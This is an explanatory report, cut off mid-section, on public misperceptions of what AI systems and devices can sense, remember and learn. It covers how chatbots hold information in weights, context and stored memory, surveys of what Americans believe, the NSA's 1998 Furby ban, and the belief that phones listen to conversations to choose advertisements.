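# Public misperception of what AI systems can sense, remember and learn, and its policy consequences

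## What it means for a machine to sense, remember or learn, and what people believe

Public misperception of AI is the mismatch between what people believe a device or an AI system can do and what it can actually do. This report covers beliefs about what machines can sense, remember and learn. These beliefs matter for policy because people, companies and governments act on them when they decide whether to allow a gadget into a building, what to type into a chatbot, or how closely to watch a car that steers itself. All three verbs come from talk about people, in whom the abilities go together. Someone who hears a remark usually remembers it for a while and may learn from it. But a designer can build a machine that has one of these abilities without the others.

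A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system operates, which they use to predict what it will do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses a related term, "folk theories", for the informal explanations people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. "Folk" describes the kind of explanation and implies no criticism of the person. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too, often alongside sound technical knowledge.

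People overestimate a system when they believe it can sense, remember or learn more than it can, and underestimate it when they believe it can do less. The more closely a person's confidence in a system matches how often it gives the right answer or can do the task, the better calibrated that person is. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred chatbot answers is well calibrated if 90 of them are right, and badly overconfident if only 60 are. A good mental model of the system is neither necessary nor sufficient for good calibration. A cook can know how far to trust an oven without knowing how a thermostat works, and an engineer who understands a language model in detail may still misjudge how often it makes mistakes.

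### Four abilities behind the word "listening"

When people complain that a device listens to them, they may mean any of four things. Having a microphone means only that the device can turn changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, which is lost a moment later unless a circuit stores it. Recording means writing the signal to lasting memory. Transmitting means sending it somewhere else, now usually to a company's servers. Inferring means working out something the signal does not directly contain, such as who is speaking or what they might buy.

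Transmitting, recording, sensing and inferring are separate abilities, and a machine can have one without another. An old landline telephone transmits speech without recording it, while a dictation machine records speech but cannot transmit it. The Furby, a toy that the US National Security Agency banned, started chattering at loud noises but could not record or transmit them. A system can also guess where someone lives without a microphone, using only a list of the places where their morning runs begin.

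A smart speaker has all four abilities and uses them in sequence. The microphone runs the whole time. A chip inside the speaker holds the last moments of sound and continually overwrites them, while a small program on the device compares them with the pattern of a wake word, such as "Alexa". When the program finds a match, the speaker sends the speech to the company's servers, where larger programs turn it into text and work out the request. The company may then keep the audio or the text for a time, called the retention period. The claim that the speaker is always listening is therefore true of the microphone and the wake-word program, but the company receives audio only when the program detects the wake word or mistakes another sound for it.

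Outsiders can check some of these abilities far more easily than others. They can open a device to look for a microphone or a memory chip, or monitor a home network to see when the device sends data and how much, though encryption usually hides the content. Inference mostly happens on a company's own computers, and evidence about it tends to come from company documents, former employees, regulators and courts, so a rumour about inference is much harder to refute than one about a microphone.

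### Weights, context and stored memory

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is built around a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The question of whether a chatbot "remembers" something has no single answer, because it can hold information in the model's weights, in the context, or in stored memory. Lin calls these parametric, contextual and external memory.

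A model's weights are the numbers inside it, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Lin describes them as a lossy and biased compression of the training data. Such a compression keeps general patterns and drops much of the detail, but a model can still reproduce some passages word for word, which is called memorisation.

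The context is the text the model receives as input when it writes a reply. It includes the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the product has added. Its maximum length is called the context window, and text outside the window does not affect the reply.

Stored memory consists of the notes, logs, user profiles, past chats and files that the product keeps outside the model. Software around the model selects pieces of it and copies them into the context. Lin places many of the privacy and governance risks in stored memory, whereas the popular worry is that the model itself has absorbed a user's secrets.

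A chatbot is roughly comparable to an office clerk. Its weights correspond to the clerk's schooling, its context to the papers on the desk, and its stored memory to the filing cabinet. But the clerk learns something from reading the papers, whereas processing the context does not change a chatbot's weights.

### Training and use

The reason lies in what a computer does during training and leaves out during use. In the main stage of training, the computer takes a stretch of text and runs the model on it, which yields a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or part of a word). It then looks at the token that really comes next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

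loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the real next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so a worse prediction costs more. The computer works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (this set of slopes is the gradient) and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

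new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later stages, called fine-tuning, also change the weights, but developers use example answers and human ratings instead of raw text.

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the computer runs only the first part of this procedure. The model produces probabilities for the next token, and software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Because there is no real next token to compare the prediction with, the computer doesn't calculate a loss or gradient and doesn't change the weights.

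Companies also have practical reasons to keep training separate from use. One set of weights serves many people at once, so a change made in one conversation would affect everyone else's replies, and a company that tested its model before release would no longer be running the version it tested. Updating during use is mathematically possible. A phone keyboard adapts to its owner's slang this way, which may be one reason people believe chatbots do too.

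In a looser sense, a chatbot does learn during a conversation. If a user explains that a "blick" is a broken umbrella, the chatbot will probably use the word correctly from then on. Researchers call this in-context learning. The definition is in the conversation's context and the model's weights do not change, so the definition is not available in a new conversation unless the product has stored a note of it.

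### One sentence, followed through the layers

Suppose a woman types "My daughter is allergic to peanuts" and asks for a birthday cake recipe. Her browser sends her message to the company's servers, where software adds it to the context along with the company's instructions. The model produces a recipe without peanuts, and its weights are exactly the same as before she typed.

Ten minutes later she asks for biscuits. The software puts the earlier conversation, including the mention of the allergy, into the context again, so the biscuits it suggests are also safe. If the conversation had run to hundreds of pages, the sentence about the allergy might have dropped out of the context window, and the software could have suggested something with peanut butter.

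A week later she opens a new chat. If the product saved a note about the allergy and copies it into the new chat's context, the reply takes the allergy into account, and it looks to her as though the chatbot has learned about her family. If the product has no such feature, or she has switched it off, the model receives no information about her daughter. The company may still have her original sentence in its logs, even though the chatbot seems to have forgotten it.

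Months later, if its terms and her settings allow, the company may include those logs in the training data for a new model. Her sentence cannot affect any weights until that training, which changes the new model and not the one she talked to. If she deletes the chat and the company erases its copy before then, the sentence will not be used in training. Deleting it afterwards does not change the trained weights. For users in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations may collect, use and keep information about identifiable people.

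### Six misconceptions, and errors in both directions

Lin sorts common claims about language models into six misconceptions. In each, people mistake something true for an account of the whole system.

| Claim | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | The main stage of training consists of next-token prediction | Products add further training, tools and search |
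| They give the average of the internet | Training fits the broad patterns of a huge body of text | Prompts and settings decide which part of that range a user gets |
| They just memorise their training data | Some passages come back word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights are fixed, the context is limited, and some products store notes | Each of the three layers keeps different things under different rules |
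| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do add separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks competently | Competence at a task is a separate matter from having beliefs or a mind |

The autocomplete claim is true of how models are trained, but it can lead to false predictions about what a product can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. All of them worked by predicting the next token, so someone who reasoned from "it only predicts words" would have badly underestimated GeneGPT. The models compared are now old, and the gap would be different today.

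DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, illustrates the misconception about filters. Part of its censorship is in the weights, and outside groups had to retrain or edit the model to reduce it. In the official app, the censorship looks like a removable layer because server-side software also interrupts replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

Lin argues for the taxonomy with well-chosen examples, but collected no new data and does not estimate how many people hold each misconception. The last row is more contentious than the others. Lin states that current models lack human-like understanding and consciousness, yet concludes that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand. The rows on memory and training are better supported because they describe how engineers build the products.

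Lin also finds these misconceptions in official rules. The American Psychological Association's publishing policy warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI tool will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that the warning lumps together products that handle storage, logging and reuse quite differently. The warning seems a sensible rule of thumb for a reviewer about to paste a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot, but it is wrong for a reviewer who runs a model on their own computer, where the text need never leave the machine.

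The same person can both overestimate and underestimate what an AI system remembers. A user may think that the model has absorbed everything they ever typed, which overestimates what the weights take in, and also that closing the window erases the conversation, which underestimates what the company stores. These beliefs are compatible because the first is about the model and the second is about the company's records. Similarly, a person can be sure that their phone records their conversations and never wonder who holds its location history. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the public overestimates or underestimates AI in general. Even a single misconception can cause both errors. Anyone who imagines a chatbot as a database of stored answers will overestimate its accuracy and underestimate its ability to handle a question that nobody has asked before.

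### What surveys have found

Many American adults believe that AI systems look up their answers in a database. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They published the full dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the questions about mechanism. Asked what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database" and 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. A further 6% believed that a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the option the pollsters counted as correct, that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

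People did better on what chatbots are for, with 86% correctly choosing that they write and answer questions in text. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% picked the answer that they read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. About half (51%) knew that a chatbot can make things up, which is called hallucination, while 21% thought that the word meant the AI creating images in its mind.

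Frequent users were more likely to know how AI systems learn, but Mishra found that regular users were no more accurate than anyone else about what happens when a chatbot answers. Among regular users, 27% were right and 44% chose the database. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know about hallucination (49% to 52%), but that gap means little. About 30% of the sample, or roughly 690 people, used chatbots at least sometimes, and the margin of error for a group of that size is nearly six points.

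The "correct" answer in this poll is also questionable, because "guessing what words should come next" is the first of the six misconceptions if taken as a full description. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so a respondent who had watched one do so had some reason to choose the option about looking up an answer in a database. The word "exact" still makes that option wrong, because the model composes the reply even after a search and can misreport the results.

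A second survey asked what AI can do rather than how it works. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public with the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and published the study. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes the method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal survey between 9 and 12 August. Both groups estimated when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

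The public and staff gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but they differed about its future. 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. Sacher and colleagues also found that 26% of US adults who use AI in their jobs said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff.

The two groups could both be wrong even where they agree. Anthropic's employees know the technology well, but they also build and sell it. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it leaves out adults who do not use the internet. Park notes that between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers dropped those answers. Including them would lower the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%.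 The public's agreement with staff about the present also reflects only those who had an opinion.

Even so, judging from the two surveys together, Americans seem to have a fair idea of what AI systems can produce but a poor idea of how they produce it. Neither survey tested this interpretation, and they were conducted a year apart with different questions and different respondents. It is plausible, though, because people can see a chatbot's output and judge it, but they can't see where their text goes afterwards or whether any weights have changed, so they have to rely on a mental model for both.

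Polls of this kind record which option people choose from a list, not what they do. Mishra may well be right to suggest that the database belief leads users to trust answers too much, but the poll did not measure whether anyone checked an answer. A proper test would give people different explanations of how a chatbot works and then measure how often they verify its replies. A larger sample does not solve this problem. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI. That result is a good measure of the worry, but it is little evidence of how the worried people picture the technology or what they do at work.

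Experiments come closer to behaviour than polls do, and two on medical diagnosis produced results that a poll of doctors' beliefs about the language model GPT-4 would not have predicted. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In another team's study, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the doctor then received a synthesis of the two assessments. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

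### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to all of the cases, from a spy agency's ban on a toy to court rulings on whether a language model contains its training text.

Memos, testimony, advertising and polls are evidence of what people believed. A policy decision is weak evidence, because an office may ban a device out of caution without believing anything definite about it.

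A belief about an AI product has to be judged against the product as it was at the time, with each ability and each layer considered separately. A company can add a memory feature or change its retention period overnight, so a belief that was false one year may be correct the next.

In this report, a decision may be a law, a ban, a purchase, a court ruling, or a driver's choice to look away from the road.

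A false belief does not always produce a bad rule. Suppose a ban costs C and would avert a loss of H if the device really had the ability people fear. The ban is worth having if the probability of that ability is greater than C divided by H. If the ban costs $1,000 and the possible loss is $1 million, a chance of more than one in a thousand is enough. A rule may also change nothing. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of academic journals had adopted policies on AI, and most of these policies required authors to disclose its use. Authors rarely did, and AI-assisted writing was no less common in those journals than in journals with no policy.

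## The Furby ban at the US National Security Agency

In December 1998 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, warned its staff not to bring Furbies into its offices. The Furby was a furry, owl-like toy that Tiger Electronics had put on sale that October for about $30. It first spoke in an invented language, Furbish, and after a day or two of play it spoke mostly English. The agency believed that the toy contained an audio recorder, but it didn't, and an unmodified Furby couldn't repeat anything said to it. The rule is easier to defend than the reason the agency gave for it, and the agency's own papers describe a calmer response than the popular story of spies panicking over a toy.

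### What the agency's staff wrote

For 25 years, most accounts of the ban relied on one newspaper story. Then 404 Media (2024) reported that someone using the name kotaKat had obtained more than 60 pages of NSA documents through a Freedom of Information Act request, sent a year earlier out of boredom. The documents include a thread from an internal mailing list, a memo on how to handle the press, and a long list of the outlets that covered the ban.

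One employee noticed Furbies in an NSA office and asked for guidance. "A new toy on the market contains an Artificial Intelligence chip", the employee wrote in a message quoted in PC Gamer's *NSA spies panicked over 'AI' Furbies way back in the late 90s*. The toys apparently learned from speech around them, so they might pick up and repeat any spoken language. HeinOnline's *Fur-bidden Tech* quotes a query about "Fropies" from someone who had heard they contained a "writeable chip" and considered that a definite security concern.

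Colleagues disagreed about how much this mattered. One suggested that the toy's infrared port could store signals from classified wireless systems nearby. Another pointed out that most devices that process speech hold a few samples of sound while they analyse it. This person asked how much each sample contained and whether the Furby cleared them afterwards, and wrote that the agency could run a study to find out, "but asking people to leave them at home sounds easier".

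Instead of running the study, the agency sent out a "Furbie Alert" on 10 December, reminding staff that they could not bring in their own photographic, video or audio recording equipment. It listed Furbies as an example, stating that they had built-in recorders and repeated what they heard in a synthesised voice. Staff who had already brought one in were told to contact a security officer. The alert did not mention artificial intelligence. It also left out the uncertainty in the thread, where one employee had asked whether the toy kept any sound.

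An employee leaked the alert to the Washington Post, which published the story on 13 January 1999. The Seattle Times ran a version titled *Spy Agency Gets Ruffled Over Furby*, in which a source on Capitol Hill said the worry was that people would take the toys home "and they'd start talking classified". Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the agency, joked that security staff would have to take the Furbies to the basement and interrogate them. When reporters asked about the ban, the agency replied with a general statement that it prohibited outside recording equipment in its work spaces, including any item with built-in recording features. The statement did not mention the Furby or withdraw the agency's claim about it.

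Scott (2023), in *Retrospective Technological Mythmaking*, studied North American press coverage from 1998 and 1999 and concluded that the agency had feared a recorder rather than an artificial intelligence. The documents, which came out after that study, suggest that some staff combined the two fears. People have to remember a phrase to learn it, so an employee who had heard that the toy learned from speech had some reason to think it also stored speech.

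### What the toy could do

The best evidence about the toy is its program. *Interactive Toy* (Hampton and Schulz, 1998) gives the source code for the main chip, with comments explaining most of the lines. David Hampton invented the Furby. In *What's Inside A Furby?*, Edgar (2000) took one apart for an Australian electronics magazine and described the hardware.

The Furby had a microphone, but the signal from it reached the processor as a pulse on a single input line, which could only be high or low. The program checked whether the sound was above a reference level and, if it was, picked one of 16 built-in responses. The toy could therefore register a loud noise, but it could not distinguish speech from other loud sounds.

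The processor had 128 bytes of working memory. Telephone-quality sound takes 8,000 samples a second at one byte each, so the longest recording that could fit is

128 bytes ÷ 8,000 bytes per second = 0.016 seconds

or 16 milliseconds, a small part of a syllable. A programmer who stored only one bit per sample, to suit an input line with two states, could have stretched this to 128 milliseconds, which is still too short for most words. Either recording would have filled all of the memory, and the program needed that memory for its timers, its motor and everything else it did.

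The employee who worried about a writeable chip was right that the toy had one. Edgar found a memory chip of a type that holds 128 bytes and keeps them when the batteries come out. According to the source code, the program saved 25 bytes there, none of which held sound. These bytes recorded the toy's age, name, voice, hunger, health and motor position, two numbers for generating random choices, and the results of any training by the owner.

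The infrared port was just as limited. Furbies used it to signal to each other, and Edgar reports that each message carried four bits of data, followed by the same four bits inverted as a check. That allows 16 messages, one of which could make a second Furby "catch" the first one's cold and start to sneeze. A television remote control could also make a Furby react, but the program had nowhere to store the remote's signal.

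Furby's English was already in the toy when it left the factory. The program gave each Furby one of four ages, each with its own table of responses, and the later tables contained more English. A counter went up as the motor moved, and when it rolled over after 512 counts, the toy moved up an age. The switch to English therefore depended on the amount of play, so an English-model Furby in a household that spoke only Finnish would have switched on the same schedule. Even at the oldest age, the program sometimes picked from the youngest table, so the toy kept some of its Furbish.

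Sources disagree about how many words the Furby had. Edgar gives 160, which the toy could combine into at least 1,000 phrases. The Associated Press reported 200 in January 1999, half of them English and half Furbish. In MEL Magazine's *Furby, International Spy* (2021), Hampton put the number at 700 or 800, which may include stored sounds or phrases as well as words. The toy could not add new words to its vocabulary.

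The Furby did learn in one limited way. Suppose a child tickled its tummy and it made a kissing sound. If the child then patted its back twice, the program saved the number of that response, from 1 to 16, and a count that made it come up more often the next time someone tickled the tummy. The program kept a separate record for each of eight triggers:

- tilting the toy
- turning it upside down
- feeding it
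- tickling its tummy
- waking it
- a loud sound
- bright light
- darkness

Furbies learned in the sense that feedback from the owner changed their later behaviour, so two Furbies with different owners could end up acting differently. But an owner could only make a Furby favour responses it already had. A choice among 16 responses takes four bits, so the choices for all eight triggers would fit in four bytes, with another eight bytes for the counts.

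### How people came to believe that it listened

Tiger Electronics sold the Furby as a toy that learned, and Gizmodo traces the agency's belief that it contained a recorder to commercials in which Furbies "learned" English over time. Roger Shiffman, the head of Tiger, said in CBS News' *Talking Toy Or Spy?* that the Furby had "absolutely no ability to do any recording whatsoever", and that he would gladly have told the agency so if anyone had asked. He then repeated the claim that had made the belief plausible, joking that the Furby had artificial intelligence but that he wasn't sure what kind of intelligence the NSA was working with.

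The design made the claim convincing. Babies babble before they pick up the language around them, and a Furby seemed to do the same. The program chose many of its responses at random, which hid how few there were. It also gave each toy its own name and one of three voices. An owner who talked to a Furby for several days and then heard it speak more English had seemingly good evidence that it was learning from them. To test this, they would have needed a second Furby that got the same amount of play in silence. Some parents worried that the toy would pick up swear words, and some owners insisted that theirs had, apparently because they misheard the built-in phrase "hug me".

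Newspapers offered better information. Scott read 130 stories that mentioned learning, speaking or understanding, and found that accurate descriptions of the toy's imitation of learning were as common as false claims of artificial intelligence. Several journalists explained that the words were already stored in the toy. This is good evidence that not everyone in the country was fooled. It is weaker evidence about the NSA's mistake, because Scott left out advertisements and press releases and did not score errors about recording. A story could have described the learning correctly and still have claimed that the Furby recorded what people said.

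### The inventor and the general counsel

Hampton told MEL Magazine that the toy's learning was "a complete illusion", and that if agency officials had called him, they would have learned that it could do none of the things they feared. He said it had scared him that the officials who protected the country's secrets believed in a trick he had designed for children.

Robert Deitz, the NSA's general counsel at the time, disagreed. He told the magazine that the agency barred all personal electronic devices, even radios, so the Furby got no special treatment. He also asked, "How do we know what the Furby can and can't do?" and said that someone could have converted one to record or hidden a recorder inside it.

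Hampton is right about the toy, but calling him would not have addressed Deitz's point about tampering, because an inventor cannot vouch for what somebody sews into a toy after it leaves the factory. A Furby would also have been a good place to hide a bug, since it already had batteries and a microphone and nobody would have been surprised to see it on a desk.

Deitz's other two arguments are weaker. The agency could easily have found out what a standard Furby could do, since a magazine writer did so with one bought from a shop. Hackaday's *The NSA's Furby Artificial Intelligence Scare* (2024) found no sign that anyone at the NSA had been interested in opening one. A ban on all electronics is also broader than the rule in either the alert or the press statement. Both prohibited equipment that takes pictures or records, so they did not cover a toy that can do neither. If every personal device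 had been forbidden, the agency would not have needed to mention a recorder. Deitz was speaking more than 20 years later, and the broader ban may have been in another regulation or an unwritten practice at the entrance.

Steven Aftergood, a well-known critic of government secrecy, joked in 1999 that the agency's security manual needed a page on dolls with tape recorders. In 2021 he called the ban perfectly appropriate and said the only possible mistake was mentioning the Furby by name, which more or less guaranteed press coverage.

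### When a rule is sound and its reason is false

The case for the ban depends on how likely it was that a Furby in the office could record. The agency's alert implied that this was almost certain, on the mistaken premise that every Furby had a recorder. A Furby could record only if somebody had altered it, which was very unlikely, but the ban also cost very little. If leaving a toy at home costs an employee the equivalent of $10 and a bug in an NSA office would do $10 million of damage, the ban is worthwhile as long as more than one Furby in a million has been altered. These figures are invented, but the real ones could differ a good deal and the ban would still be worthwhile.

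Nobody took a Furby apart, but this was probably not careless, because it is hard to see what result would have changed the agency's decision. If engineers had found a recorder, the agency would have banned the toy. If they had found none, a guard at the entrance still could not have known whether the next Furby was a standard one. To admit them safely, the agency would have had to open every Furby. The employee who thought it easier to ask people to leave them at home therefore had a good argument, whatever was inside the toy.

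The argument depends on Furbies being useless at work. An employee with a hearing aid cannot leave it at home, so a ban would seriously burden that person, and the agency would have to find out what the hearing aid could store and transmit. A false belief about the device could then easily lead to a bad decision.

A false reason can also do harm when the rule is sound, because people use the reason to decide what else the rule covers. An employee who opened a Furby and found no recorder could reasonably conclude that the ban did not apply to it. Someone who believed the alert might leave the Furby at home but bring in a gadget that transmits speech without recording it, as some later internet-connected toys could. A rule about recorders also would not have covered devices that reveal a person's location, such as the fitness trackers that became a problem for the military.

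The ban seems to have done little harm beyond taking up some staff time and drawing mockery. Tiger's sales don't appear to have suffered. Scott gives gross Furby sales of $60 million in 1998, when the toy was on the market for only three months, and more than $200 million in 1999. Hampton recalls meeting a man at a conference who said he had got the Furby banned from the NSA, and thanking him for the free publicity. An unaltered Furby could not have leaked anything for the ban to prevent, and none of the published accounts mentions an altered one.

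### Aircraft and hospitals

Retellings of the story often add two more bans. One is at a US Navy shipyard, which MEL Magazine places in Norfolk, Virginia, and HeinOnline in Portsmouth. The Navy found no documents in response to VanHooker's request, *Furby Information (U.S. Navy)*. The claim therefore has no official record to support it, but a ban is still possible, since an office may not keep a notice about a toy for decades.

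The other is by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States. CBS News and 404 Media report that it banned Furbies during take-off and landing, in case they interfered with the aircraft's equipment. Scott cites an FAA historian who calls the ban a rumour, and a 1999 Wall Street Journal report that airlines were treating the Furby like any other electronic device. Most likely, a general rule about electronics applied to the Furby too. Edgar notes that the toy had no off switch, which would explain why airlines asked passengers to take the batteries out.

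The airlines presumed that the toy might interfere and did not wait for proof. This was reasonable for much the same reason as at the NSA. A cabin crew cannot test every gadget passengers bring on board, and going without a toy for a few minutes is a small inconvenience for a child.

Hospitals also worried that Furbies could interfere with medical equipment, and a children's hospital in Scotland stopped giving them to patients. In 1999 Kok-Swang Tan, a scientist at Canada's health ministry, tested this by running Furbies beside 13 kinds of medical device, including incubators, ventilators, infusion pumps, dialysis machines and pacemakers. None of the devices malfunctioned. The toy's electric and magnetic fields were about 70 times weaker than those of a digital telephone. Tan tested only two Furbies, but they all had the same design, so there was no reason to expect others to be very different.

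A similar test could not have reassured the NSA, because a spy who altered a Furby would have made sure it looked like all the others. The hospitals were worried about accidents, such as a Furby stopping a ventilator, and nobody was trying to cause one. They also had more to gain from a good result, because a sick child could then keep the toy.

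## The belief that phones listen to conversations to choose advertisements

Unlike a Furby, a smartphone can record speech, send it elsewhere and run software that picks out words. People who suspect their phone of eavesdropping are right about what it can do, but whether companies use it that way is an open question. In the usual story, someone mentions trainers to a friend, sees an advertisement for trainers the next day and concludes that the phone was listening. No researcher has caught a company choosing advertisements this way, but the belief is so common that an American media company sold small businesses a service that supposedly did it.

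### Who believes it

In May 2019 Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, surveyed 1,006 US adults by telephone. Among those with a smartphone, 43% believed that their phone recorded their conversations without permission.

A more detailed survey followed in spring 2023. Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *My phone must be listening!*, asked 886 daily smartphone users in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland why someone might see an advertisement for something they had just talked about. They registered their hypotheses before collecting answers. In the United States, 72% thought it at least somewhat likely that a device had listened, compared with 57.1% in Poland and 55.8% in the Netherlands. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 43% and 72% is not good evidence that the belief has spread.

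Before offering any explanations, the researchers asked people for their own. These are the answers from respondents who said that such an advertisement had appeared on their own device:

| Explanation | United States (233 people) | Netherlands (168) | Poland (123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device was listening | 47.2% | 20.2% | 27.6% |
| Companies had data about them | 21.0% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Coincidence | 9.0% | 10.1% | 4.1% |
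| The conversation made them notice the advertisement | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Did not know | 12.9% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Gave no clear reason | 19.7% | 36.3% | 41.5% |

Many of the people who gave no clear reason told a story that hinted at eavesdropping, so the figures for listening are probably too low. But when shown a list of explanations, American respondents on average rated three others as more likely than eavesdropping: that companies knew their interests, that they had searched or shopped for the product, and that the conversation had made the advertisement stand out. Hardly anyone had thought of the last explanation unprompted. Eavesdropping seems to be the explanation that comes to mind most easily, and many of the 72% seem to hold it alongside others without being sure of it.

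Belief in eavesdropping was stronger among people with a conspiracy mentality, which the researchers measured by agreement with statements such as that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions. The correlation was 0.38 in the United States, 0.37 in the Netherlands and 0.28 in Poland, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that between 8% and 14% of the variation in belief is associated with conspiracy mentality. Most of the variation must therefore have other sources, and it would be a mistake to treat the belief as a symptom of paranoia.

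Segijn and colleagues found no link between the belief that phones listen to conversations and how good people considered themselves at using technology. The belief was stronger among people who had seen advertisements matching their conversations often or soon after talking. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether these experiences produce the belief or whether believers are quicker to notice a match.

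In a LocalCircles survey in India, 67% of smartphone users reported seeing advertisements that followed their voice conversations, up from 53% four years earlier, according to Moneylife's *Are Smartphones Listening?*

### What researchers found when they tested phones

During the 2017–18 academic year, a team led from Northeastern University in Boston looked for apps that secretly sent out sound, pictures or video (Pan, Ren and colleagues, *Panoptispy*, 2018). The team collected 17,260 Android apps, most from Google's store and the rest from three Chinese stores, and first examined their code without running it. About 44% of the apps asked for permission to use the microphone, and a similar share contained code that could record sound. Neither figure shows how many apps actually record, because developers often ask for permissions they never use and copy in code that never runs.

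The team then ran 9,100 of the apps on ten real phones, mostly choosing apps that asked for access to the camera or microphone. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for up to 16 minutes, while the app's internet traffic passed through a server that let the researchers read encrypted messages. Another program searched the traffic for the bytes that mark the start of a sound, image or video file. To check the method, the team wrote an app that uploaded such files, and the researchers recovered every type except raw, uncompressed sound. They also left a sound clip on each phone to see whether any app would steal stored files.

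None of the apps sent out audio. The researchers found 21 cases of apps sending pictures or video and classed 12 of them as leaks, because users would not have expected them or the files were sent unencrypted. GoPuff, a delivery app, recorded its own screen from the moment it opened and sent the video, which could include the customer's postcode, to the analytics company Appsee. A conference app sent 45 screenshots to another company, including one of a message to a contact. Android did not require either app to ask for permission. GoPuff removed the Appsee code after the researchers reported it.

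The team ran roughly 9,000 apps in this study and caught only three secretly capturing the screen, but Consumer Reports later wrote that 9,000 were doing so.

In 2019, the security company Wandera ran a test that was closer to the stories people tell. As Help Net Security's *Is your smartphone secretly listening to you?* describes, staff left an iPhone and a Samsung phone in a room where pet food videos played for 30 minutes a day on three days, and an identical pair in a silent room. All four phones stayed locked, with Facebook, Instagram, Amazon and other apps installed and every permission switched on. Wandera compared the phones' battery and data use, and its researchers told Consumer Reports that they had found no evidence of secret recording. The test was much smaller than Northeastern's, with only four phones and a few apps, but it included iPhones and a comparison with phones in a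 silent room.

### What the tests rule out

Suppose that one app in every 3,000 uploaded ordinary sound files under the conditions of the Northeastern test. The probability that all 9,100 apps would pass is

(1 − 1/3,000)^9,100 ≈ 0.05

or one in twenty. The result is therefore good evidence that such apps, if there were any, were rarer than that among apps of the kind tested. It is also good evidence against the simplest version of the belief, in which ordinary apps constantly send recordings to advertisers.

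The tests by Pan and colleagues would have missed an app that transcribed speech on the phone and uploaded only the text. The researchers saw two voice assistants, Hound and Robin, work this way. A continuous recording of speech compressed to 8,000 bits per second takes up about 86 megabytes a day. If a phone's owner and the people nearby speak 15,000 words a day, at six bytes each, the transcript takes up only 90 kilobytes. The researchers also inspected by hand every transmission of 100 kilobytes or more, but a whole day's transcript could have been smaller than that.

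Kröger and Raschke (2019), in *Is My Phone Listening in?*, list other gaps in the Northeastern study. The team did not test iPhones, examine what apps do in the background, or use the apps as a person would. Tests of apps also cannot rule out listening by Apple and Google, whose operating systems control the microphone and whether the screen shows that it is on.

Antonio García Martínez, a former product manager at Facebook, argued that mass eavesdropping would need too much computing power and data. Kröger and Raschke reply that an app could avoid most of that computing and data use by waiting for words such as "love" or "enjoyed" and analysing only the speech around them. They also point out that companies have already used phone microphones for marketing. Several hundred apps detected ultrasonic beacons, tones too high for people to hear that companies hid in television commercials or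 played in shops to track what people watched and where they went. These apps detected signals designed for them and did not need to understand speech.

Kröger and Raschke conclude that nobody has found evidence of large-scale eavesdropping for advertising, and that nobody has disproved it either. Both points are correct, but the lack of evidence should count for more, because a secret scheme would need engineers to build it and advertisers to pay for it, and any of them could expose it. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about the belief for years, says one of his main reasons for doubt is that nobody has produced an experiment showing it happen (posts collected in Willison, 2026). The argument that eavesdropping would take too many resources has weakened since 2019, because phones now transcribe speech much better, so the lack of any witness or successful demonstration is now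 the better reason for doubt.

### How advertisements match conversations without a microphone

Suppose Maria has dinner at Tom's flat and tells him she wants to go camping. The next morning Tom sees an advertisement for tents. He has never searched for one, so he suspects his phone was listening. The advertisement could have reached him in several other ways.

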